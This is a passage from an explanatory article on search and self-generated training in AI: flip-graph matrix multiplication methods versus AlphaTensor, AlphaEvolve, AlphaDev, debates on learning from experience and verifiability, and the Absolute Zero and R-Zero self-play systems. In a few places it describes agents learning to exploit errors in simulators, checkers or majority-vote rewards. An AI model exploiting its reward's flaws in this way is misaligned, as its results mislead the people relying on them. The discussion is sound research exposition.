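This step, called a reduction, saves a multiplication. The flip graph has a point for every correct method (counting methods that differ only by symmetry as one) and a link for every flip or reduction. The search repeatedly moves to a random neighbour, taking any reduction it finds. It has no policy or value function and does not improve with experience.

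For 2 × 2 matrices modulo 2, Strassen's method is eight steps away from the schoolbook method. For 3 × 3 matrices, over 95% of walks reached the record of 23 multiplications within ten million steps, and none found a method with 22. A C program covers a hundred million steps within minutes and uses almost no memory.

Larger matrices required a more organised search. Kauers and Moosbauer collected 20,000 methods with a given number of multiplications, ran walks from randomly chosen members until they had 20,000 methods with one fewer, then repeated the process. Starting from the schoolbook method, they matched or beat the best known count for every size up to 5 × 5, except for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2, where they got stuck at 97 multiplications and AlphaTensor had reached 96. When they started from AlphaTensor's method instead, they found one with 95 "within seconds". For 4 × 4 by 4 × 5 matrices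 modulo 2, they found a method that uses 60 multiplications, compared with AlphaTensor's 63.

At the end of 2022 AlphaTensor still had an advantage on the largest problem. A year later, Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication*, started from the schoolbook method and reached 94 multiplications on a single processor thread. They made two changes to the walk. When the walk had gone too long without a reduction, it took a step that added a multiplication, which let it leave dead ends. It also began with flips confined to a 2 × 2 corner of the problem and gradually spread to the rest. An ordinary walk on the 5 × 5 problem had not removed any of the schoolbook method's 125 multiplications after a hundred million steps. With the second change, the count began to fall after about a hundred steps. The full search ran for up to 100 rounds of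 about six billion steps each.

AlphaTensor also benefited from smaller sizes, since it found its 47-step method only when it trained on many sizes together. Building up from small problems seems to help with matrix multiplication whether or not the search involves learning.

*Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (Moosbauer and Poole, 2025) then restricted the walk to symmetric methods. Strassen's method is symmetric because rotating the three lists in every product gives back the same set of products. Under this restriction, the program can perform three flips with the computation needed for one, and it has far fewer methods to explore. The search found a 93-step method for 5 × 5 matrices within a few minutes on a laptop. For 6 × 6 matrices, it cut the record from 160 steps to 153, using about 80 hours of processor time.

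One AlphaTensor run, by comparison, took about 30 years of chip time. This comparison somewhat overstates the walks' advantage, because an AlphaTensor run covered many sizes at once and the laptop figure excludes the trial and error of choosing a starting point. Assuming symmetry was also a guess, and it can fail. For 4 × 4 matrices, Moosbauer and Poole found no symmetric method with fewer than 49 multiplications, though they knew that asymmetric ones with 47 existed.

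Researchers are still extending the technique. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) joins the graphs for different sizes, so that a walk can add a row or column to the problem and later remove one. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) reports that, as a rule of thumb, the more pairs of products in a method that could take part in a flip, the further the method probably is from the smallest possible number of products. The paper suggests spending more of the search on methods with many such pairs. Counting these pairs partly serves the purpose of AlphaTensor's value estimate, which was trained to make a similar kind of judgement.

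### AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's own next improvement on the 4 × 4 problem came from a language model. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that improves computer programs by repeated editing and selection. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It draws a program from a database, along with some others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt together with their scores.
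2. A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash or the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro) proposes edits to the code.
3. The system runs the edited program and scores it. Candidates that do badly on easy tests never get to the harder ones.
4. The new program and its score go into the database, where good programs are more likely to serve as the basis for further edits.

For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve edited a program that searches for multiplication methods, rather than editing the methods directly. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it designed parts of a gradient-based procedure that starts with rough numbers in the lists $u$, $v$ and $w$ and keeps adjusting them to reduce the error. After 15 successive edits, the program found a way to multiply 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve improved the best known counts for 14 matrix sizes. On more than 50 other mathematical problems,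 it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

AlphaEvolve generates its own attempts, as AlphaTensor did, but does not train on them, so earlier attempts affect later ones only by appearing in the prompt. Its language model's skill at editing code comes from earlier training, much of it on text and code that people wrote. That skill matters a good deal, since Novikov and colleagues found that the system did better with better language models. FunSearch, DeepMind's similar system from 2023, needed millions of samples from a language model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands.

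### Counts in different number systems

AlphaEvolve's method with 48 multiplications and AlphaTensor's with 47 work in different number systems, so their counts are not directly comparable. AlphaTensor's method relies on arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's method fails there because it uses the coefficient ½ as well as the square root of −1, and dividing by 2 is impossible modulo 2.

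Some methods carry over from arithmetic modulo 2 to ordinary arithmetic. Kauers and Moosbauer tested theirs with Hensel lifting, a standard technique for correcting a method that is right modulo 2 so that it is right modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on. Each stage requires solving a set of linear equations, and if they have no solution, the method cannot be extended. All of Kauers and Moosbauer's 47-step methods for 4 × 4 matrices, over 100,000 of them, failed at the first stage. This suggests that AlphaTensor's best-known record depends on a peculiarity of arithmetic modulo 2, though it doesn't prove that 47 steps are impossible in ordinary arithmetic. By contrast, all the symmetric methods that Moosbauer and Poole found extended to the whole numbers, so they work in any number system.

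The table lists only methods that also work on blocks.

| Matrices | Year | Method | Multiplications | Number system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1969 | Strassen's method applied twice | 49 | Any |
| 4 × 4 | 2022 | AlphaTensor | 47 | Modulo 2 |
| 4 × 4 | 2022 | Flip graph, from the schoolbook method | 47 | Modulo 2 |
| 4 × 4 | 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex |
| 4 × 4 | 2025 | Variant of AlphaEvolve's method | 48 | Rational |
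| 5 × 5 | 2021 | Numerical optimisation | 98 | Any |
| 5 × 5 | 2022 | AlphaTensor | 96 | Modulo 2 |
| 5 × 5 | 2022 | Flip graph, from AlphaTensor's method | 95 | Modulo 2 |
| 5 × 5 | 2022 | Flip graph | 97 | Any |
| 5 × 5 | 2023 | Adaptive flip graph, from the schoolbook method | 94 | Modulo 2 |
| 5 × 5 | 2025 | Flip graph with symmetry | 93 | Any |

*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) presents the rational variant. This variant makes the result more useful because complex coefficients turn blocks of real numbers into blocks of complex numbers, which take more work to multiply. Its exponent is about 2.792, compared with Strassen's 2.807, so matrices of size 4,096 need 12.2 billion multiplications instead of 13.8 billion. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*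 (2026) has since improved the variant's accuracy. The 5 × 5 record does not yet beat Strassen's exponent, which would take a 5 × 5 method with at most 91 multiplications or a 6 × 6 method with at most 152.

Critics soon pointed to older methods that seemed to match or beat AlphaEvolve's. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for users of the Maple algebra software, cites Winograd's method and Abraham Waksman's 1970 improvement on it, which takes only 46 multiplications. Waksman's method is better for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of numbers. But both older methods rely on swapping the factors in a product, which generally isn't valid when the entries are themselves matrix blocks, so they can't be applied recursively. Novikov and colleagues' claim to the first improvement on Strassen in this setting in 56 years therefore holds if "this setting" means methods that work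 recursively.

Whether 47 multiplications are enough over the complex numbers remains an open question. *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, still listed it as unsolved in August 2026. Epoch AI thinks 48 is unlikely to be the minimum, and warns that a solution might come from more computing power alone and teach mathematicians nothing.

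### Sorting and quantum circuits

DeepMind reused AlphaTensor's method at least twice. AlphaDev, from 2023, played a single-player game in which each move added one low-level processor instruction to a program for sorting a few numbers. Its designers said it produced correct routines that ran faster than the best human-written ones.

*Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) disputes AlphaDev's speed claim for the routine that sorts three numbers. The paper offers a plain C/C++ version and times both on 32,768 random cases. AlphaDev's took about 4% longer, or 6% after subtracting a fixed 75,740 nanoseconds from both times, even though the C/C++ version compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. These timings come from one online run with one compiler, so they don't settle which routine is faster in general. But they do show how much weaker a speed record is than a multiplication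 count. Anyone can check that a routine sorts three numbers correctly by testing all 13 possible orders, counting ties, but its speed depends on the compiler and the machine.

AlphaDev's routines seem useful as parts of larger programs. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) used them to sort the smallest pieces in merge sort and quicksort. In merge sort, the routines for six, seven and eight items gave consistent speed-ups on lists of 10,000 to a million items. Most of the routines that accept a varying number of items gave no significant improvement.

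The second system, AlphaTensor-Quantum, stayed closer to the original. It reduces the number of T gates in a quantum circuit, which are especially resource-intensive on error-corrected quantum computers. A tensor can describe the relevant part of the circuit, and each rank-one piece in a decomposition of that tensor requires one T gate, so the game is much the same. *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (2024) reports that the system matched or beat earlier methods on every test circuit it could handle without splitting. Some of the gains were small, such as 23 T gates instead of 24 on one circuit and 33 instead of 34 on another. On an 8-bit adder, which the researchers had split into parts, it used 139 T gates, while the best earlier method used 129.

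The results improved a great deal when the researchers let the system use "gadgets", known constructions that replace several T gates with the equivalent of fewer. The same two circuits then needed the equivalent of 8 and 12 T gates, compared with 16 and 24 for the standard constructions with gadgets. The adder's count fell from 114 to 94. People had invented the gadgets and changed the game to reward their use, and the agent worked out where to use them.

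### Learning, search and framing

Random flips can reach the 47-step method for 4 × 4 matrices from the schoolbook method, so finding it did not require learning. However, Kauers and Moosbauer already knew that such a method existed when they searched. In the half-century before AlphaTensor, nobody had found one or had much reason to expect one, and Kauers and Moosbauer call the result unexpected. Their first 5 × 5 record also started from AlphaTensor's solution. AlphaTensor deserves credit for showing that better methods existed, although flip-graph search needs so little computing power that researchers could probably have run it many years earlier, had someone thought of it.

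The two methods differ mostly in how they frame the problem. Both use the tensor and the exact check, which mathematicians had worked out long before. But AlphaTensor must choose among about 10¹⁴ moves at each step on the 4 × 4 problem, and without training it has no chance of choosing well. A flip graph offers far fewer moves. Starting from the schoolbook algorithm for 3 × 3 matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer counted 600 algorithms two steps away, about 20,000 at three steps and nearly 600,000 at four, roughly a thirtyfold increase per step. Random choice is good enough here because there are so few options and every point in the graph is a correct algorithm.

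Framing also set limits that no amount of training could overcome: the restriction to whole numbers put AlphaEvolve's 48-step method out of AlphaTensor's reach.

Learning was still essential to AlphaTensor as DeepMind built it. Without training on its own games, the agent's best result on the 4 × 4 problem was 60 multiplications. Learning used computation in place of insight into the problem's structure, and once people had that insight, they no longer needed the learner. Several of AlphaTensor's developers, including Matej Balog and Alexander Novikov, went on to build AlphaEvolve, which keeps the automatic scoring but drops the training on self-generated games.

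AlphaTensor's method can substitute for insight into a problem, so it is still valuable where nobody has that insight yet. It carried over to sorting with a new set of moves and a new reward, whereas flips apply only to sums of rank-one tensors.

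## Three views of how far self-generated experience can go

AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and the Go programs all worked on problems that people could state exactly. Most useful work can't be stated that way, and researchers disagree about how much of it a system could learn from its own attempts. Some expect self-generated experience to overtake human data as the main source of progress in AI. Others expect it to be limited mostly to tasks where results can be checked easily and reliably. Still others think that human data and human-built environments will remain the main source of progress, and that self-generated training mostly draws out abilities a model already has. These positions overlap, and some people hold parts of more than one.

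### The case for experience

The best-known statement of the optimistic view comes from two leading figures in reinforcement learning. David Silver was the first author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Richard Sutton devised temporal-difference learning, the method that Tesauro used in TD-Gammon. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

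1. Imitating people can make a system competent at many things, but probably not superhuman at most of them. New theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries are missing from human data because nobody has made them yet.
2. In mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the human data that is good enough to improve a strong system, or soon will.
3. Further progress needs data that gets better as the system gets better. A learner soon outgrows any fixed procedure for generating data, but its own interactions with an environment keep pace with it.
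4. The world offers plenty of rewards that don't depend on an expert's opinion, such as costs, error rates, exam results and energy use.
5. Today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a good enough starting point.

They conclude that experience will eventually provide far more data than humans do, and that in many fields it will produce abilities beyond those of any person.

Go illustrates the third step most clearly, because in self-play the opponent improves along with the learner. AlphaTensor is a more mixed case. Its synthetic demonstrations came from a fixed procedure, the kind of data Silver and Sutton expect a learner to outgrow. As they would predict, the agent did much better when it also learned from its own games, but without the demonstrations it did no better than the schoolbook method.

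The fourth step concerns where rewards come from. When developers train a chatbot on human preferences, a person judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement", and they think it limits how good the system can get, because a rater will mark down a good idea he doesn't appreciate. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happened. People can still supply these, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty, whereas an expert who predicts from the recipe that the cake will be good is prejudging it.

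Agents trained on human ratings can probably improve further than Silver and Sutton suggest when they write that such agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. A rater can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced, so the agents are limited by what people can recognise, which in some fields is far beyond what people can produce.

A system that maximised a single measurement, such as profit, would make a poor general assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward with two levels. A neural network takes the user's goal and selects which measurements to reward and how to combine them. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. Feedback on the user's satisfaction corrects the network when the combination is wrong, so a little human feedback can guide a lot of learning. They also want agents to learn continuously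 over months or years, to act through software and scientific instruments as well as text, and to plan with a "world model", which predicts the consequences of an action. AlphaGo Zero didn't need to learn such a model because the rules of Go gave it an exact one.

Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. But few domains suit this approach better than formal mathematics, where a program can check every step of a proof. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement learning systems never moved from simulations with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. They expect agents that combine the breadth of language models with real-world experience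 to do so. Their examples of health and education agents are hypothetical, however, so there is much less evidence for the fourth step than for the third.

### Ineffable Intelligence and the dispute over simulation

Silver is now trying to put a stronger version of this view into practice. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI startup*, reported in January that he had left to start Ineffable Intelligence. The company raised $1.1 billion that year. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia, one of its investors, describes the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with "No pre-training. No imitation." An investor's description of this ambition is not evidence that it will work.

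The plan repeats the step from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero on a much larger scale. It also goes further than the 2025 essay, which proposed building on existing language models and keeping their breadth. AlphaGo Zero could do without human games because everything about Go follows from its rules. A superlearner needs a substitute for those rules. Sequoia describes this substitute as "a world built to teach it", which suggests at least some simulation.

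Sutton is sceptical of that approach. He has called synthetic data a mistake, and he thinks the world is too large for any simulator to capture. A simulator contains only what its builders knew or guessed, and an agent that learns inside it will learn their errors. Suppose a program for simulating materials overestimates the strength of one type of chemical bond. An agent that searches for strong materials will tend to find ones that rely on this bond, and those materials will fail in the laboratory. More training makes the problem worse, because the agent gets better at exploiting the error.

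Silver and Sutton leave this disagreement unresolved in their joint essay. They dismiss fixed procedures for making synthetic data, yet they list readings from a materials simulator among the grounded rewards that an agent might use. Simulation is attractive because it is fast. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, and no laboratory works at anything like that rate. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a drug designed by AI would still need real trials, and they suggest that such delays might naturally limit how quickly AI systems improve themselves.

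A learner without human data may also be limited in what it can discover. *The Superlearner*, by Index Ventures, another of the company's backers, predicts that a successful system would rediscover and surpass humanity's greatest inventions, "from language and science to mathematics and technology". Mathematics is a reasonable candidate because its results follow from axioms and rules of proof. But although a group of simulated agents might invent a language of their own, they could not work out the vocabulary of English from first principles, because it is a set of conventions among people. To talk to its users, the superlearner would have to learn those conventions from people at some point.

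### As far as checking reaches

The second position is that the limit of self-generated experience depends on the task, and above all on how easily someone can check the results. It makes no prediction about human data as a whole. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the observation that many problems are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku can take an hour to fill in and a few seconds to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, are about as hard to check as to do. Some are harder to check, such as proposing a healthy diet. Anyone can suggest bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether that diet is good for people in general.

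Wei's argument has two premises. The first is that reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, so whoever can check solutions automatically can build a training environment. The second is that neural networks learn the most when they get a large number of accurate scores quickly. His conclusion, which he calls "verifier's law", is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

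Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reaches a similar conclusion in *Verifiability* by comparing AI with ordinary software. He argues that someone forecasting the effect of computers on jobs in the 1980s should have asked which tasks, such as bookkeeping, people could specify as a fixed procedure. For AI, he thinks the best predictor is whether a system can practise the task, which means it can start again after a failed attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each one. Otherwise, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills learned elsewhere will carry over. Karpathy thinks this is why language models have improved unevenly, with mathematics and code ahead of creative and strategic work.

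A related quantity, the generation–verification gap, makes the idea measurable for a particular model. Song and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Mind the Gap*, where language models check their own answers. Let $f$ be the model's usual distribution of answers to a question $x$, and let $f_w$ be the distribution after the model has checked its answers and kept or favoured the ones it rates highly. If $u(x,y)$ is the true quality of answer $y$, then

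$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim f_w}[u(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim f}[u(x,y)]$$

Checking produces this improvement before any training. If developers then train the model on the answers that passed, it can learn to produce answers of that quality directly.

Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly, and its check accepts 90% of the right answers but also 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones pass, so 66% of the accepted answers are correct, a gap of 36 percentage points over the model's own accuracy. On harder questions, where the model is right only 1% of the time, the same check accepts 22 wrong answers for every right one. Only about 4% of the accepted answers are correct, and the gap shrinks to three points. An exact checker would accept only correct answers in both cases. Exact checking therefore matters most on hard problems, where nearly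 all attempts fail and even a small rate of false acceptances can let through more wrong answers than right ones.

The gap can also be zero. If a model is unsure what year a minor politician was born, it checks its answer with the same unreliable memory that produced it. Training tends to close a gap, since it brings the model's usual answers up to the level of the ones that passed. AlphaGo Zero had a similar gap between the network's first choice and the result of its search, but that gap stayed wide to the end of training because a better network also made the search better.

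### What made AlphaTensor's problem suitable

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. TensorGame has all of them, whereas testing a diet has few.

| Property | TensorGame | Testing a diet |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | The board is clear, and fewer moves are better | People may weigh weight, strength and lifespan differently |
| Checking takes seconds | A computer adds up the pieces and compares them with the target | Effects on health can take years to appear |
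| Many solutions can go through the check at once | 1,600 actors played games at the same time | Each diet needs its own volunteers |
| The check has little noise | Exact arithmetic gives the same answer every time | People differ and don't always follow the diet |
| Solutions can be ranked by quality | Each move costs a point, and an unfinished board costs more | Measurements such as blood pressure allow some ranking |

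TensorGame also had advantages that are not on Wei's list. Its moves had exactly predictable effects, running the problem backwards produced solved examples, and AlphaTensor could use changes of basis and learn from smaller matrix sizes first. AlphaTensor did far worse without the solved examples or the changes of basis, so it might have failed on a problem that had a perfect checker but lacked these features.

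AlphaTensor also needed to succeed only once. A chatbot has to answer questions it has not seen before, but a new multiplication method remains useful even if the system that found it can do nothing else. Wei makes the same point about AlphaEvolve, which "overfits", in machine learning terms, to a single problem. This is harmless when the problem is valuable and unsolved, but such a success is weak evidence that the system has a general skill.

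A solution that is easy to check may still be hard to find. A single multiplication can check the two prime factors of a 600-digit number, but no known method can find them on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time. Wei's fifth property partly deals with this example, because a near miss in factoring looks no better than a wild guess. But even a graded score can mislead, as the bound in TensorGame does at the start of Strassen's method.

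Wei's law applies only to solvable tasks, which makes it hard to refute. If AI systems keep failing to find a method for multiplying 3 × 3 matrices with 22 multiplications, a supporter can reply that none exists. Wei also makes a more testable prediction, that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years. A fair test would use problems with known solutions and hide those solutions from the system.

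The boundary between checkable and uncheckable tasks is also blurred. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this two-way division to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One commenter on the post expects AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks. On that view, AI would automate designing a diet before writing philosophy, because a trial of the diet can eventually give an answer that people accept.

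People can also move the boundary by preparing a way to check answers in advance. A competition problem is trivial to check once someone has written down the answer, and code is quick to check once someone has written good tests. Wei calls this "front-loading" the work. The system can then make any number of attempts.

### Human data and human-built environments

The third position emphasizes what people provide in advance, and it draws on how developers build language models. A model gets most of its knowledge from human text. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already does at least occasionally, so it mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. People also decide which abilities to work on, because they choose the tasks and build the environments and checkers. On this view, progress will depend on the supply of human data and environments, and self-generated experience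 will make that supply go further without replacing it.

Karpathy, whose account of verifiability supports the second position, has since moved part of the way towards this one. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) says that what models are good at depends on some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". Many checkable tasks are left out of training because they have little commercial value. Some improvements that look like general progress have a more specific cause. OpenAI's models became much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Karpathy attributes to a large amount of chess data that someone at the company decided to add. He was speaking from memory and had no controlled comparison, so the example is suggestive at best.

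He also describes failures just outside the areas that developers have worked on. Leading models could restructure a 100,000-line program, but when he wanted to wash his car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, they might advise him to walk. He also struggled to get them to simplify a small program for training language models. He suspects that training gives little or no reward for elegant code. He sees no fundamental obstacle to such a reward and thinks the labs just haven't built one. This view fits the second position as well as the third, since it treats the gap as work that people have yet to do.

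Chess is also the best counter-example, because AlphaZero mastered it without a base model whose abilities training could draw out. The third position is therefore false as a claim about self-play in general. It could be true only of language models, or of tasks for which nobody can write down rules as complete as those of chess.

Even for language models, training that only strengthens existing abilities could bring harder problems within reach. If a model solves a type of problem once in a hundred attempts, training may teach it to solve that type almost every time. It might then succeed once in a hundred attempts on some harder problems that it could never solve before, and training could start again from there. Experiments are needed to show whether such steps add up to something new or soon run out.

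Supporters of the third position also need to show that people must keep contributing. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey language model training with this question in mind and arrange the possibilities on a ladder:

| Level | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| L0 | People judge individual attempts |
| L1 | A reusable evaluator applies standards that people have supplied |
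| L2 | Rewards no longer depend on human evaluation |
| L3 | The system also generates tasks and experience without continued human design |
| L4 | The model, rewards, tasks and environments all develop together |

Yang and colleagues describe the top level as an idealisation. Even at that level, people may have supplied the objectives, initial data, tools and environments, because the ladder measures only what people must keep doing while the system learns. AlphaTensor would be at about L2, because exact arithmetic scored the games but people had chosen all the matrix sizes.

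How far the method can go depends heavily on whether people must contribute once or continually. People had to supply the rules of Go only once, however many games the program played. If an environment for software or science works the same way, it hardly matters that people built it. But if each new skill needs its own environment and each improvement in the model makes the old tasks too easy, people remain the bottleneck. AlphaTensor provides some support for the second possibility, since its designers had to rework the game before it could rediscover the Fourier transform.

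### Can a closed system learn anything new?

Some sceptics make a more general objection, which would apply to every form of self-play. A system that learns only from its own outputs, they argue, cannot end up with more information than it started with. A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives this argument a precise form. Let $W$ stand for the facts about the world, $D$ for the data a model has learned from, and $S$ for the data that the model then generates. If nothing else comes in from outside, the generated data can depend on the world only through the original data, and

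$$I(W;S) \le I(W;D)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds no matter how much computation the model does. Adding random noise doesn't help either, since random numbers carry no information about anything else.

The inequality is correct, but it does not rule out learning by self-play, because mutual information does not measure the work needed to find something out. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and they determine the result of every position under perfect play, and therefore the best moves, without stating them. By the measure in the inequality, someone who has only read the rules already has complete information about how to play perfectly, even though they would lose to a decent club player.

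A closed system can produce knowledge that people lack, because computation can work out what the rules only imply. By working backwards from checkmate, programmers have found the correct result for almost every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, without using any human games. The number of multiplications needed to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices likewise follows from the definition of matrix multiplication, but nobody knew a method that used only 47 modulo 2 until AlphaTensor found one. The same applies to mathematical proofs, which follow from axioms.

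This reply works only for questions whose answers follow from the rules. Self-play at chess cannot reveal the melting point of tungsten or the side effects of a drug, because the rules of chess contain no information about either. Silver and Sutton agree with the sceptics on this point. They write that an agent trained on the expert opinion of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and would have needed observations and experiments to do better. They warn that an agent without such contact with reality will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They propose opening the system to that contact, so the closed-system argument does not apply to their proposal.

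Language models fall between chess and experimental science. Their training data contains a vast number of facts about the world, and nobody has worked out everything those facts imply when combined. A model could in principle connect a result in one field with a problem in another and reach a conclusion that appears nowhere in its data. If the necessary observation is missing, or the data is wrong, the model has to get the information from outside.

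A checker can be the source of that information. When AlphaTensor's reward depended only on clearing the board, the system was closed. When the researchers added a bonus for running quickly on a particular chip, each timing carried information about the chip that was not in the definition of matrix multiplication. Much of the resulting algorithms' advantage disappeared on a different chip. Such information can arrive slowly, however, because a pass-or-fail test supplies at most one bit, whether it takes a microsecond on a processor or five years in a hospital.

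Some checkers bring in no information from outside the system. Karpathy suggests that almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, and that a group of language models might judge writing reasonably well. But if the judges learned from the same data as the model doing the writing, they add no new facts about what readers like. They can help that model apply standards already in the data, which may be worth a lot, but they cannot correct an error they have all learned.

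### The four disputed questions

The closed-system argument therefore can't decide between the three positions. Four narrower questions divide them, and researchers can test all four.

The first question is whether training on self-generated experience gives a language model new abilities or mostly draws out those the base model already has. One common test compares the two models on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. This can show whether the trained model solves any problems that its base model cannot solve even with many attempts.

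The second question is whether learning can continue for long without new help from people. Silver and Sutton's argument depends on experience that keeps improving as the learner improves. Yang and colleagues warn that self-generated tasks may become less varied, and that a model and its evaluator may adapt to each other without the model improving by any independent standard.

The third is the amount of computation required. A method that works in principle may need too much to matter, particularly if each further gain takes many times more than the last. AlphaZero needed thousands of chips to learn chess, and a game of chess is shorter and takes less computation to simulate than a week of software development or a chemistry experiment.

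The fourth is how well the method works when checking is inexact. Self-generated experience could spread to most kinds of work if noisy measurements and the judgements of other models are good enough, but it will stay largely limited to games, proofs and code if systems mainly learn to exploit their checkers' errors.

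## Whether language models can learn from themselves what they could not do before

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, so everything it could do at the end came from training. A language model starts with considerable ability, so higher scores after training on self-generated experience may mean only that it has become more consistent. A model that only becomes more consistent will stop improving once it reliably does everything its base model could sometimes do. Since 2025 several groups have tested whether models also learn something new, mostly with fairly small models in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

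### How a model sets its own problems

In Absolute Zero, a system from a group based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, one language model is both proposer and solver. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, build every problem from a short Python program, an input, and the output the program produces. Hiding one of the three makes a problem: the solver has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. A round of training for the first two types goes like this:

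1. As proposer, the model sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a new program and input, with instructions to make them different.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output, so the proposer doesn't need to know the answer to its own problem. The system discards programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs.
3. As solver, the model attempts the problem several times, and Python checks each answer.
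4. The proposer earns a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded. The solver earns a reward for each correct answer.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles. The new problem goes into a store of examples for later rounds.

For program-writing problems, the proposer takes a program from the store and writes new inputs and a short description. The solver sees half of the examples and must write a program that also works on the other half.

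If $\bar r$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the solver gets a problem right in 2 of 8 attempts. Then $\bar r$ is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. The reward is 0 if all 8 attempts succeed, because the solver has nothing left to learn from that problem, and also 0 if all 8 fail, because there is no successful attempt to reinforce. Between these extremes, the reward is higher for harder problems.

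R-Zero, developed mainly at Tencent's AI laboratory in Seattle, works without the Python interpreter. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of the same base model and train them in turn, freezing one while the other learns. The proposer writes mathematics questions in ordinary language. Since no program can supply the answers, the system treats the solver's most common answer as the correct one. If $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that give this answer, the proposer earns

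$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right| - \rho\right)$$

where $\rho$ is a penalty for repetition, equal to the share of the batch made up of similar questions. This reward is highest when half the attempts agree. The table compares the two formulas for eight attempts, leaving out R-Zero's penalty. (In its experiments R-Zero used ten attempts.)

| Attempts out of 8 | Absolute Zero, if this many are correct | R-Zero, if this many give the most common answer |
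|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Cannot occur |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

More importantly, Absolute Zero rewards correct answers, while R-Zero rewards agreement among the solver's attempts. If the solver makes the same mistake in five of eight attempts and is right in two, R-Zero gives the proposer a reward of 0.75 and then trains the solver to repeat the mistake. As a safeguard, the solver trains only on questions where between three and seven of ten attempts agree, because very low agreement often means that the question is unclear.

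This removes some bad questions but can't detect a mistake that most attempts share. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge the majority answers. It accepted 79% in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third, as the questions became harder. By the third round, more than a third of the answers the solver was learning to give were probably wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that, in general, the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the more it is exposed to errors the model makes consistently.

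### How much the models gained

Both groups tested their models on standard benchmarks that were not used in training. The table gives average scores in per cent. Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and OctoThinker is a version of Meta's Llama with extra training.

| Method | Base model | Tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Programming | 56.6 | 61.6 |
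| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Mathematics | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Absolute Zero | Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 42.6 | 49.9 |
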